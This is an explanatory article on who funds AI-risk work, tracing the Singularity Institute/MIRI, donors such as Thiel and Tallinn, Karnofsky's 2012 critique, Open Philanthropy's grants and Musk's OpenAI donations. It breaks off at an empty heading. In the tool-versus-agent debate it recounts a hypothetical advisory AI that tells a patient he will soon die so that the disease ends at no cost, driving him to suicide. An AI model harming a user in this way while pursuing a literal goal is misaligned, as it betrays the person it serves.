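# Who pays for work on AI risk: effective altruist philanthropy, technology donors and the concerns about their money

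## The organisations, the movements and the ways money reaches them

AI-risk organisations are nonprofits, academic centres and campaign groups that work mainly on severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Others measure what AI systems can do, train newcomers, write policy proposals or campaign in public. Many are most concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2000 most of their money has come as gifts from a few fortunes made in technology and cryptocurrency. Much of it has passed through foundations and advisers close to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Critics say this arrangement creates conflicts of interest, makes the field dependent on very few donors, narrows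 its thinking and buys political influence.

Gifts matter so much to work on AI risk because it has few paying customers. If researchers find a way to keep a powerful AI system under control, everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so nobody has much reason to pay. AI companies are a partial exception, since they can use some of the research, but a group that lives on their fees would find it hard to criticise them. Other fields with this problem rely on government grants and university salaries, but for years work on AI risk got little of either.

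The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, fitted particularly poorly into established academic fields. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its staff at first wrote for the public and ran a conference, then turned in 2013 to mathematical research on how a reliable artificial agent could reason, and since 2023 have put policy and public warnings first. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy examined MIRI in 2016, the institute had a budget of about $2 million a year and worked outside mainstream academia. Its research often fell within no academic subfield, and few people had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to draw less money from traditional sources than most other research it might support, and counted that as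 a reason to give. This implies that safety research closer to mainstream computer science had better prospects of traditional funding.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a charity that began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI, which gave it substantial early support. It runs workshops on reasoning that use ideas from decision theory and psychology to help people form accurate beliefs and change their habits. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk from AI.

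Governments have since begun to pay for some of this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a small online grantmaking platform, lists an American programme called AI Forge that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on topics such as the control and robustness of AI systems. It also lists a British fund of over £27 million for alignment research, though its backers also include private donors and AI companies.

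### Effective altruism, the rationalists and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where limited money and work do the most good. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* also includes acting on the answer in its definition. The name dates from 2012, but the moral argument is older. As an AFP explainer in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard recounts, the philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because the distance makes no moral difference.

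The movement's early institutions applied this mostly to poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which rates charities by the good they do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income. Today EA's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Many EA donors never give to AI work.

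The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, the site he launched in 2009. Its members try to form true beliefs and make good decisions, drawing heavily on probability and research on cognitive bias. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and both put great weight on preventing human extinction. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligent AI before LessWrong existed, while effective altruism started from a question about giving and took up AI as one of several causes. Rationalism carries no duty to donate, even for members who expect AI to kill everyone.

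Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, but none of them will if humanity goes extinct, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit to people today. The philosopher Brian Berkey told AFP that longtermism came to play a very central role in EA.

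Even a good objection to longtermism leaves part of the case for funding AI-risk work intact, because someone who expects the danger within a few years can justify the spending by the lives of people already born. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, argues for haste because transformative AI may arrive that soon, but adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if it arrives later.

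### The routes money takes

The simplest route is a direct gift from a person to an organisation. A late 2024 version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 distinct donors since 2000. Only ten of them, a mix of individuals and institutions, had given $500,000 or more.

A foundation grant puts professional staff between the donor and the recipient. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, takes advice from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. By 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

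Some grants pay for a named project, while others are general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Manifund records a general support grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. General support lets an organisation change its plans without asking permission, and it pays for the rent and salaries that project grants often don't cover.

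In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them decide which grants to make. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund gave this account while raising money for more regranting, and one success doesn't show how many other grants failed.

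New projects are often not legal entities. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity houses the project and holds its money, so donors can get a tax deduction before the founders have set up their own charity. *Find funding fast* describes how Manifund offered fiscal sponsorship and payout handling to a new public listing of AI safety projects seeking donors.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants to working charities later, sometimes years later. The money legally belongs to the sponsor as soon as it is donated, so anyone tracing a grant through tax records will usually find the sponsor's name but not the donor's.

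Rich donors can also use an adviser to help them decide where to give. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving plans for them and runs private funds for those giving more than $100,000. It sends reports on these funds to the donors but does not publish them. Longview says this allows the funds to back riskier or confidential projects, but it also keeps those projects out of public view.

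Funders in this field both make gifts and invest in companies, receiving shares from which they may profit. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that, by default, it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that when they make grants for AI policy they have no financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The same money can therefore be recorded both as an investment in an AI company and as a gift to malaria prevention.

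### How to read the totals

Published totals differ even for one funder in one year. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 across its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work (training people and supporting the networks they work in). Manifund puts the same funder's AI safety giving for that year at $409 million.

Manifund's compiler got that number by adding two public lists of grants, 189 worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. Neither list matches the categories in Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, which, going by its description, leaves out policy. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund also pays for governance and policy, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. The other fund's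 name suggests it covers more than AI, so part of the $85.0 million may have gone to something else.

Those differences make Manifund's total broader, but at least one other difference has the opposite effect. The $351 million exceeds everything on the Navigating Transformative AI list, including policy grants, so at least $27 million of it must come from the second fund, unpublished grants, or grants that the database assigns to another year. All these differences partly cancel out, leaving a gap of $58 million between the two totals, and an outsider cannot tell from the public lists how much each difference contributes.

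The published grant lists can change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it lists the "vast majority" of grants, typically within a few months, but groups some together and in rare cases withholds one if publishing it could endanger the recipient or spoil its work.

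A delay of a few months in listing grants can matter a lot while spending is rising. At the start of November 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. Three grants that Coefficient Giving had already announced were missing from its database: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians. Together, these three are worth about as much as the 75 listed.

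Funding figures can also be confusing because people count the money at different stages. A pledge may cover many years or never be paid. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, which could mean anything from about €7 million to €17 million a year. The Navigation Fund, a foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money, and the promise is no longer on the foundation's website.

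A commitment is firmer, since the funder has approved a particular grant, but the funder may pay it in instalments. According to press reporting cited by Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, had by late September 2026 announced $815 million across all its causes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. All three figures are correct, though the largest is about four times the smallest. Counting commitments is normal in philanthropy, and the Gates Foundation does so in its *Committed Grants* database. The database excludes investments, and the foundation refers readers to its tax filings for the definitive list.

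Double counting happens when one funder pays another. Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot appears in Coefficient Giving's total, and if BlueDot then grants part of it to a student, the same dollars appear in BlueDot's total. Manifund warns of this but thinks it has little effect on the overall picture, which is plausible while the intermediaries remain tiny compared with the largest funder. Announcements by recipients are a bigger problem. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation's commitments came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), among others. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to those funders' own totals would count most of it twice.

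People also disagree about what belongs under "AI safety". SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI work and the rest for causes such as biosecurity and longevity. Manifund's table nonetheless credits SFF with $35 million. Longview Philanthropy's giving for 2025 appears as "over $50 million" in its own review of the year, over $60 million in a staff member's post and over $75 million in a later job advertisement. The last figure covers every cause Longview supports. All three may be true, since each is only a minimum.

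Compilers guess at the totals for funders that publish nothing. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast about $354 million for Longview for the whole of 2026 by doubling the rise in its running total, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. By November the Bulletin had replaced that forecast with $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of some 4,900 grants, and says that its totals for funders that do not report are best guesses and that AI software assigned most of the cause labels.

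American tax returns provide a slower way to check that a grant arrived. US charities must file a return each year, and MIRI posts its own back to 2000. A charity's public return gives the total it received but usually omits the donors' names, while a private foundation's return lists the grants it paid. Comparing the two can confirm that the money arrived, but often not until more than a year after the grant was announced.

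## Individual donors and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2014

The Singularity Institute began with very little money, provided by its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. In tax filings up to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as creating a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", meaning that its goals were in harmony with what humans want. Early donors were therefore paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as well as for research on making it safe.

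In 2011 a prospective donor with no ties to the institute reviewed its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results as *SIAI—An Examination*. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. A year later it had $95,000 according to one filing and $165,000 according to another. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to the filings, no public funds went into these grants, which fits the accounts of founders paying the early bills.

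The institute's income rose steadily from 2006 because a few larger donors arrived. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together these gifts came to $323,000, most of the donations the institute received that year. By 2009 its budget was a little over half a million dollars, and its reserves were too small to run it for a year without new gifts. *SIAI—An Examination* describes the extent of its reliance on a few large donors as surprising, given an initial expectation of many small ones.

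### Peter Thiel, matching drives and the Singularity Summit

Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, was the best known of these donors. In February 2006 he offered $100,000 in matching funds for a donation drive called the Singularity Challenge, and he also joined the institute's advisory board. In May 2007 he reportedly provided half of the $400,000 in the next drive. The filings show only $125,000 from him that year, but his gift and Cartmell's add up to exactly $200,000, so the two men may have shared the match. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000.

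In a matching drive, a large donor promises to give a dollar for every dollar other people give, up to a limit and usually before a deadline. Suppose the limit is $100,000 and other people give $60,000. The institute receives $120,000, and the large donor keeps the other $40,000. Small donors find this attractive because each dollar they give seems to bring in two.

Whether a matching offer really doubles a gift depends on what the large donor would have done otherwise. If Thiel would have given $100,000 anyway, someone who gave $100 raised the institute's income by only $100. If he would have withheld any money that other donors didn't match, the same gift raised the institute's income by $200, but the extra $100 was no longer available for Thiel's other causes. These included anti-ageing research, to which he promised $3.5 million in September 2006, and the Seasteading Institute, which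 aims to set up self-governing communities on the ocean and to which he pledged $500,000 in 2008. A donor who cared only about AI would be glad to draw money away from these causes, but one who also valued research on ageing would have less reason to be.

It is not known what Thiel would have done if a drive had failed. But he had joined the advisory board and helped to start the institute's conference, so it's hard to believe he would have withdrawn his support because small donors fell $40,000 short. Even a match that doesn't change the large gift can be useful, since a deadline makes people act and a successful drive reassures the large donor that others care, but this is a weaker claim than telling donors that their gifts will be doubled.

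The conference was the Singularity Summit, which the institute started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The 2007 Summit cost about $102,000. Attendance was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. The Summit also brought in supporters such as Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member. MIRI lists his gifts at $26,500.

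### Why Jaan Tallinn gave

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, came to the institute after reading Yudkowsky. In April 2026 MIRI put his total giving at $1,631,447, within $5,000 of Thiel's. That figure includes gifts made after 2014 and matching funds that his gifts brought in, so his early giving must have been smaller.

Tallinn explained his thinking in May 2011 in a phone call and emails with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the two disagree about most of what matters to a donor. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient looking for a cure doesn't ask whether the research will also produce something he can sell. He admitted that he knew little of the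 institute's research output, but thought its most important contribution was pointing out the problem, and it was the first group to bring it to his attention. He could vouch that its people were very intelligent and understood what needed solving. He also thought they had enough money for what they were then doing, and wanted them to work out how to use more.

Karnofsky wanted evidence that this particular team could do useful work. He saw few technical credentials, and suggested that a group with real insight into AI should be able to produce something commercially valuable along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn did not think safety research needed to produce such by-products.

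Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and was also doubtful. Tallinn had compared their efforts to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

This disagreement comes up often in the funding of AI-risk work. Tallinn gave because the problem was important and hardly anyone else was working on it. Karnofsky accepted that the problem might be important, but did not think he could judge from this whether a donation would help.

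### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky had been sceptical since at least June 2010, when he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). The following year he asked its staff to list everything they were doing. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) start with a plan by Michael Vassar, a leading figure at the institute, for a panel of eminent experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition.

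Karnofsky (2012) set out his case in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He first restated the institute's argument, which held that someone may build a machine far more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. The machine would probably act to maximize a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and would be so powerful that nobody could stop it. Human values are a tiny part of what a machine could value, so unless its designers took great care over the utility function, it would destroy us.

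Karnofsky thought that a machine of this kind would be extremely dangerous even if its designers took great care. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute had an apparently airtight proof that its design was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Cryptographers, who have had decades of practice, regularly prove that a system is secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

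Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and might be impossible. He argued that this did not count against working on it unless there was a safer alternative.

Karnofsky believed there was a safer kind of AI, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. Both a tool and an "agent" calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool only reports the answer, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can leave out that last step, as they do with most software, and a very intelligent tool could then help people solve the remaining safety problems. Karnofsky argued that by assuming advanced AI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

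Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that a tool powerful enough to matter would be much less safe than it sounds. Its users often could not check its advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they would have to trust that the protein would work. The designers would also have to specify what counts as a good answer, and a small mistake could be fatal. He gave an example from a LessWrong commenter: a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system, predicting how he will react, tells him that he is certain to die soon. The patient kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that preventing such failures would take the same specialists the institute wanted to hire to work on agents.

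He also disputed that most software only gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams to build advanced AI were careful enough to make only tools, the seventh might build an agent because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had anticipated this point, writing that anyone that reckless would hardly bother to use the institute's theory, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

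Yudkowsky's examples show that leaving out the last step doesn't make a system safe, and because companies had commercial reasons to build agents, it made sense not to rely on everyone leaving it out. But Karnofsky had also complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the question in its first twelve years, and a good answer written in reply to him did not refute that. Muehlhauser accepted that many of the institute's arguments were vague or not yet written down.

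Karnofsky also thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He argued that its theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence and took roughly the form the institute expected. If specialised AI systems kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time people needed it. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

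Muehlhauser replied that the institute's case did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not automatically do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. The institute wanted to train experts who could judge, among other things, which research would stay relevant as AI changed. Karnofsky pointed out that this made the mission much broader, so donors would have to trust the institute's general ability rather than judge it on whether it delivered one specific result. He had not seen enough to justify that trust.

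### The institute's record as an organisation

The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about that general ability. He wrote that the institute had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures outsiders could use to judge its success. Its supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but he could find no achievements to back this up. Although the institute's stated purpose was research on Friendly AI, its staff appeared to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other outreach. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky blamed the theft on poor hiring or poor financial controls.

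Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. He defended the outreach, arguing that a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute could find neither the money nor the mathematicians without first building a community of supporters.

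Karnofsky also answered an argument he often heard from the institute's supporters, that with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success makes a donation worthwhile. He had argued elsewhere that this reasoning is invalid, and he noted that the institute's own leaders rejected it too. They claimed that the chance of making a difference was not tiny. Without the appeal to tiny probabilities, donors have to consider the quality of the organisation.

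He advised donors to stop giving for the time being. People who wanted to reduce existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for the institute to improve or for a better organisation to appear. Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding such a fund is not bound to follow the donor's wishes, and that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it. He added that good management costs money and that donors find it dull to fund.

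Some of the institute's supporters were unconvinced by the point about cost. Many of the improvements Muehlhauser listed had been cheap, and he traced several to ordinary advice in a beginners' guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky gave a different account of why the money had mattered. He said that he had known he could not run the organisation, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donors had kept it running long enough to find Muehlhauser.

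Yudkowsky's account can be read as showing that patient donors saved an organisation that few others would have supported, and that it then improved. It can also be read as showing that their patience let it operate for years without basic management, since its main supporters gave because the cause was important and did not insist on results.

### Reforms and the start of CFAR

The reforms had started before Karnofsky published his critique, so they were not all due to it. The institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development in September 2011. By then, an employee who had joined at the end of 2009 had consolidated the bank accounts and arranged for three or four people to check them regularly. When the critique appeared, the institute also had a strategic plan and was issuing monthly updates, and Karnofsky welcomed both.

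In 2012 the institute spun off its rationality training as CFAR. That December it sold its name, its web address and the Summit, which had started to earn money, to Singularity University, and the next month it renamed itself MIRI. The institute was turning to mathematics when its staff met Karnofsky again in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's notes (2013) describe a series of research workshops and a mathematician still developing a result from one held in November 2012. After more than a decade of relying mainly on individual gifts, the staff were also trying grant applications to see whether they worked.

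Much of CFAR's early money came through MIRI from people who had given to reduce the risk from AI. These donors had two main reasons to accept this use of their money. Workshops might attract talented people to the problem, and so ease the shortage of mathematicians that Muehlhauser had described, and they might make existing researchers better at their work. Muehlhauser recalled that one reason for launching CFAR was that the institute's own staff needed to become more rational. He also thought CFAR would have more chances than the institute to develop something people would pay for.

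*SIAI—An Examination* had followed the same reasoning before CFAR existed. Its writer had pledged to pay for one person to attend a short rationality camp run by the institute, hoping it might produce someone who would later solve a problem. This argument depends on whether the training works and whether the people it reaches then work on AI. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he saw no good evidence that the people behind them were unusually rational themselves, an awkward objection for a charity that planned to teach rationality.

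### Tallinn's new institutes and Thiel's departure

In 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that he knew of between two and five research groups that took AI safety seriously, and that the world needed many more. He later helped found two organisations, as MIRI notes in its list of major donors. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014, he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent American nonprofit, with a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark.

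These gave the field some of the standing that Karnofsky had found missing at the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser had already compared his own organisation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saying that a university centre could publish academic papers and lend the subject credibility, while an independent institute was freer to do work that academics would find strange. Tallinn now supported both kinds of organisation, and he later gave much more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about MIRI, and the grantmaker he led became its largest donor.

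Thiel's support did not last, and by April 2026 MIRI listed the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors, meaning donors who had given less than $500 in the previous five years. As early as 2012, Karnofsky doubted that Thiel had ever shared the institute's views. He had watched Thiel speak at Singularity Summits and gathered that Thiel wanted innovation in general to go faster, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel might be giving because he liked the Summit or wanted more interest in ambitious technology. Thiel's other giving fits that guess, since his foundation's total gifts to the institute come to less than half of his single pledge to anti-ageing research.

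## Open Philanthropy and the first large grants, 2015 to 2021

In January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe, about six times as much as either Thiel or Tallinn has given MIRI. Most of the money was for technical work, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply (CSER 2015). The institute had just held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for such research. AI research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had signed it, as had the founders of DeepMind. Musk said that their agreement had persuaded him.

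The Future of Life Institute held a competition in which a panel chose among written proposals, whereas earlier patrons had picked an organisation they liked and sent it money. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants entered, and 37 teams won a total of about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Other winners planned to study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, how a system could notice that it was in an unfamiliar situation, and how to keep people in control of autonomous weapons. CFAR won $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to help pay for one part-time researcher.

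Musk's gift covered only $6 million of this round, and he had required the institute to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. That was awkward because many projects were short. If the panel had split the first year's $2 million evenly between one-year and three-year projects, it would have spent only $1 million in each of the next two years and left $2 million unused.

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, by then a technical adviser, and thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. They attended the final panel meeting and gave enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. They also asked applicants whether short projects could run longer, so that Musk's money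 could cover more of them.

The staff had some complaints. The institute had passed on its reviewers' estimate of how many first-round proposals were very good, but the staff found significantly fewer when they read them. GiveWell attributed the gap to the institute both asking Open Philanthropy for money and advising it on how to spend it. The organisers had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the sums no longer seemed worth the paperwork. This may be why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind most AI progress since.

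### OpenAI's billion dollars

Musk's other large gift of these years went to OpenAI, which he co-founded as a nonprofit in late 2015. Its founders announced $1 billion in commitments. According to OpenAI (2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless and promised to cover any shortfall. The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, including a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy. The total was roughly $135 million, about a seventh of the announced sum.

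OpenAI published these figures while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, but his own testimony supports them. In 2023 he wrote that he had given $100 million, but under oath in April 2026 he put the figure at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

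Musk gave in quarterly instalments, so he could stop. In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that advanced AI would cost billions of dollars a year and began discussing setting up a company. OpenAI says that Musk wanted to own a majority of it, control the board and be chief executive. It also says that he withheld his donations during the negotiations, so Reid Hoffman, another donor, had to cover salaries. Musk told the court that he had lost confidence in the other founders.

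Musk also acknowledged that no contract set out the terms of his gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had relied on OpenAI's charter and nonprofit status. In his lawsuit, he claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning it into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The case was decided on the filing deadline, so it did not settle what OpenAI's founders owed its early donors.

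### How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI work

GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those distributing malaria nets. Moskovitz and Tuna had a much larger fortune to give away and were open to causes that lacked such evidence. GiveWell and Good Ventures set up Open Philanthropy to look for these causes, with Karnofsky in charge. The Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy* says that Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* inspired Moskovitz and Tuna, and that they became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their money.

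Its staff chose causes first and grants second. Making grants was not the top priority in the first couple of years, as Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, recalled. They used three tests to choose a cause. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and effort it already gets. Tractability is how much progress more money could buy. Effective altruists sometimes write the tests as a product:

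good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness. The last factor is large for a neglected problem because each dollar adds a larger percentage to a small budget. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.1% to one that spends a billion. Open Philanthropy did not put exact numbers into this formula for AI, and mostly used the three criteria as headings for a discussion.

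AI risk did well on the first two tests. The possible harm was enormous, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that few people or organisations worked on it full time. Tractability was the weak point. When Open Philanthropy made its 2015 grant, it thought it was too early to be confident about which research would matter, and that the projects might contribute nothing useful.

The neglectedness test can mislead, because experts may have good reasons for ignoring a problem. In a September 2016 essay on issues where he had changed his mind, Karnofsky wrote that he used to assume AI researchers had strong, unstated reasons for not worrying, and that his own distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. He concluded that most of them had no such reasons and had not looked at the question closely, after getting to know them better, seeing how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*,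 and hearing reports from the conference in Puerto Rico. That year he also put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years.

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk, but that alone did not answer his 2012 criticisms of the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015 and a major one in 2016. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million to the cause, according to a report the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

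### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in August 2016, was for $500,000 over one year. The grant followed a more thorough review than any AI-risk organisation had been through before. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add and because one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is a 7. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgements.

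Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, and two of them read each paper in detail. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

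The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out as something few computer scientists could have written. In discussion, the advisers suggested that the five results together were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic.

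MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were very weak evidence about the quality of the research. Suppose reviewers would dislike the papers 80% of the time if the work was good and 90% if it was bad. Someone who started at even odds would still think, after a bad review, that there was a 47% chance the work was good. But a group whose work was poor would also benefit from making that prediction. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress and treated its conclusion as uncertain.

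Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because it doubted the research. It still made a smaller grant, for several reasons. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and most of the advisers and staff at Open Philanthropy thought this deserved some support. MIRI might also draw new people into the field, and its unusual pessimism might help it spot flaws in standard approaches. Part of the grant was payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. One consideration against MIRI was Open Philanthropy's belief that its undiplomatic way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

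Given these considerations, the staff thought they could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000 because it would best signal their view that MIRI had substantial value but did not deserve full funding. It was also close to what they expected to give good academic groups. The sum was therefore not an estimate of what the research was worth. Choosing an amount partly to send a message makes sense if other donors are watching, and MIRI (2016) did announce the grant as its largest to date and its second-largest single contribution.

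### The larger grants to MIRI

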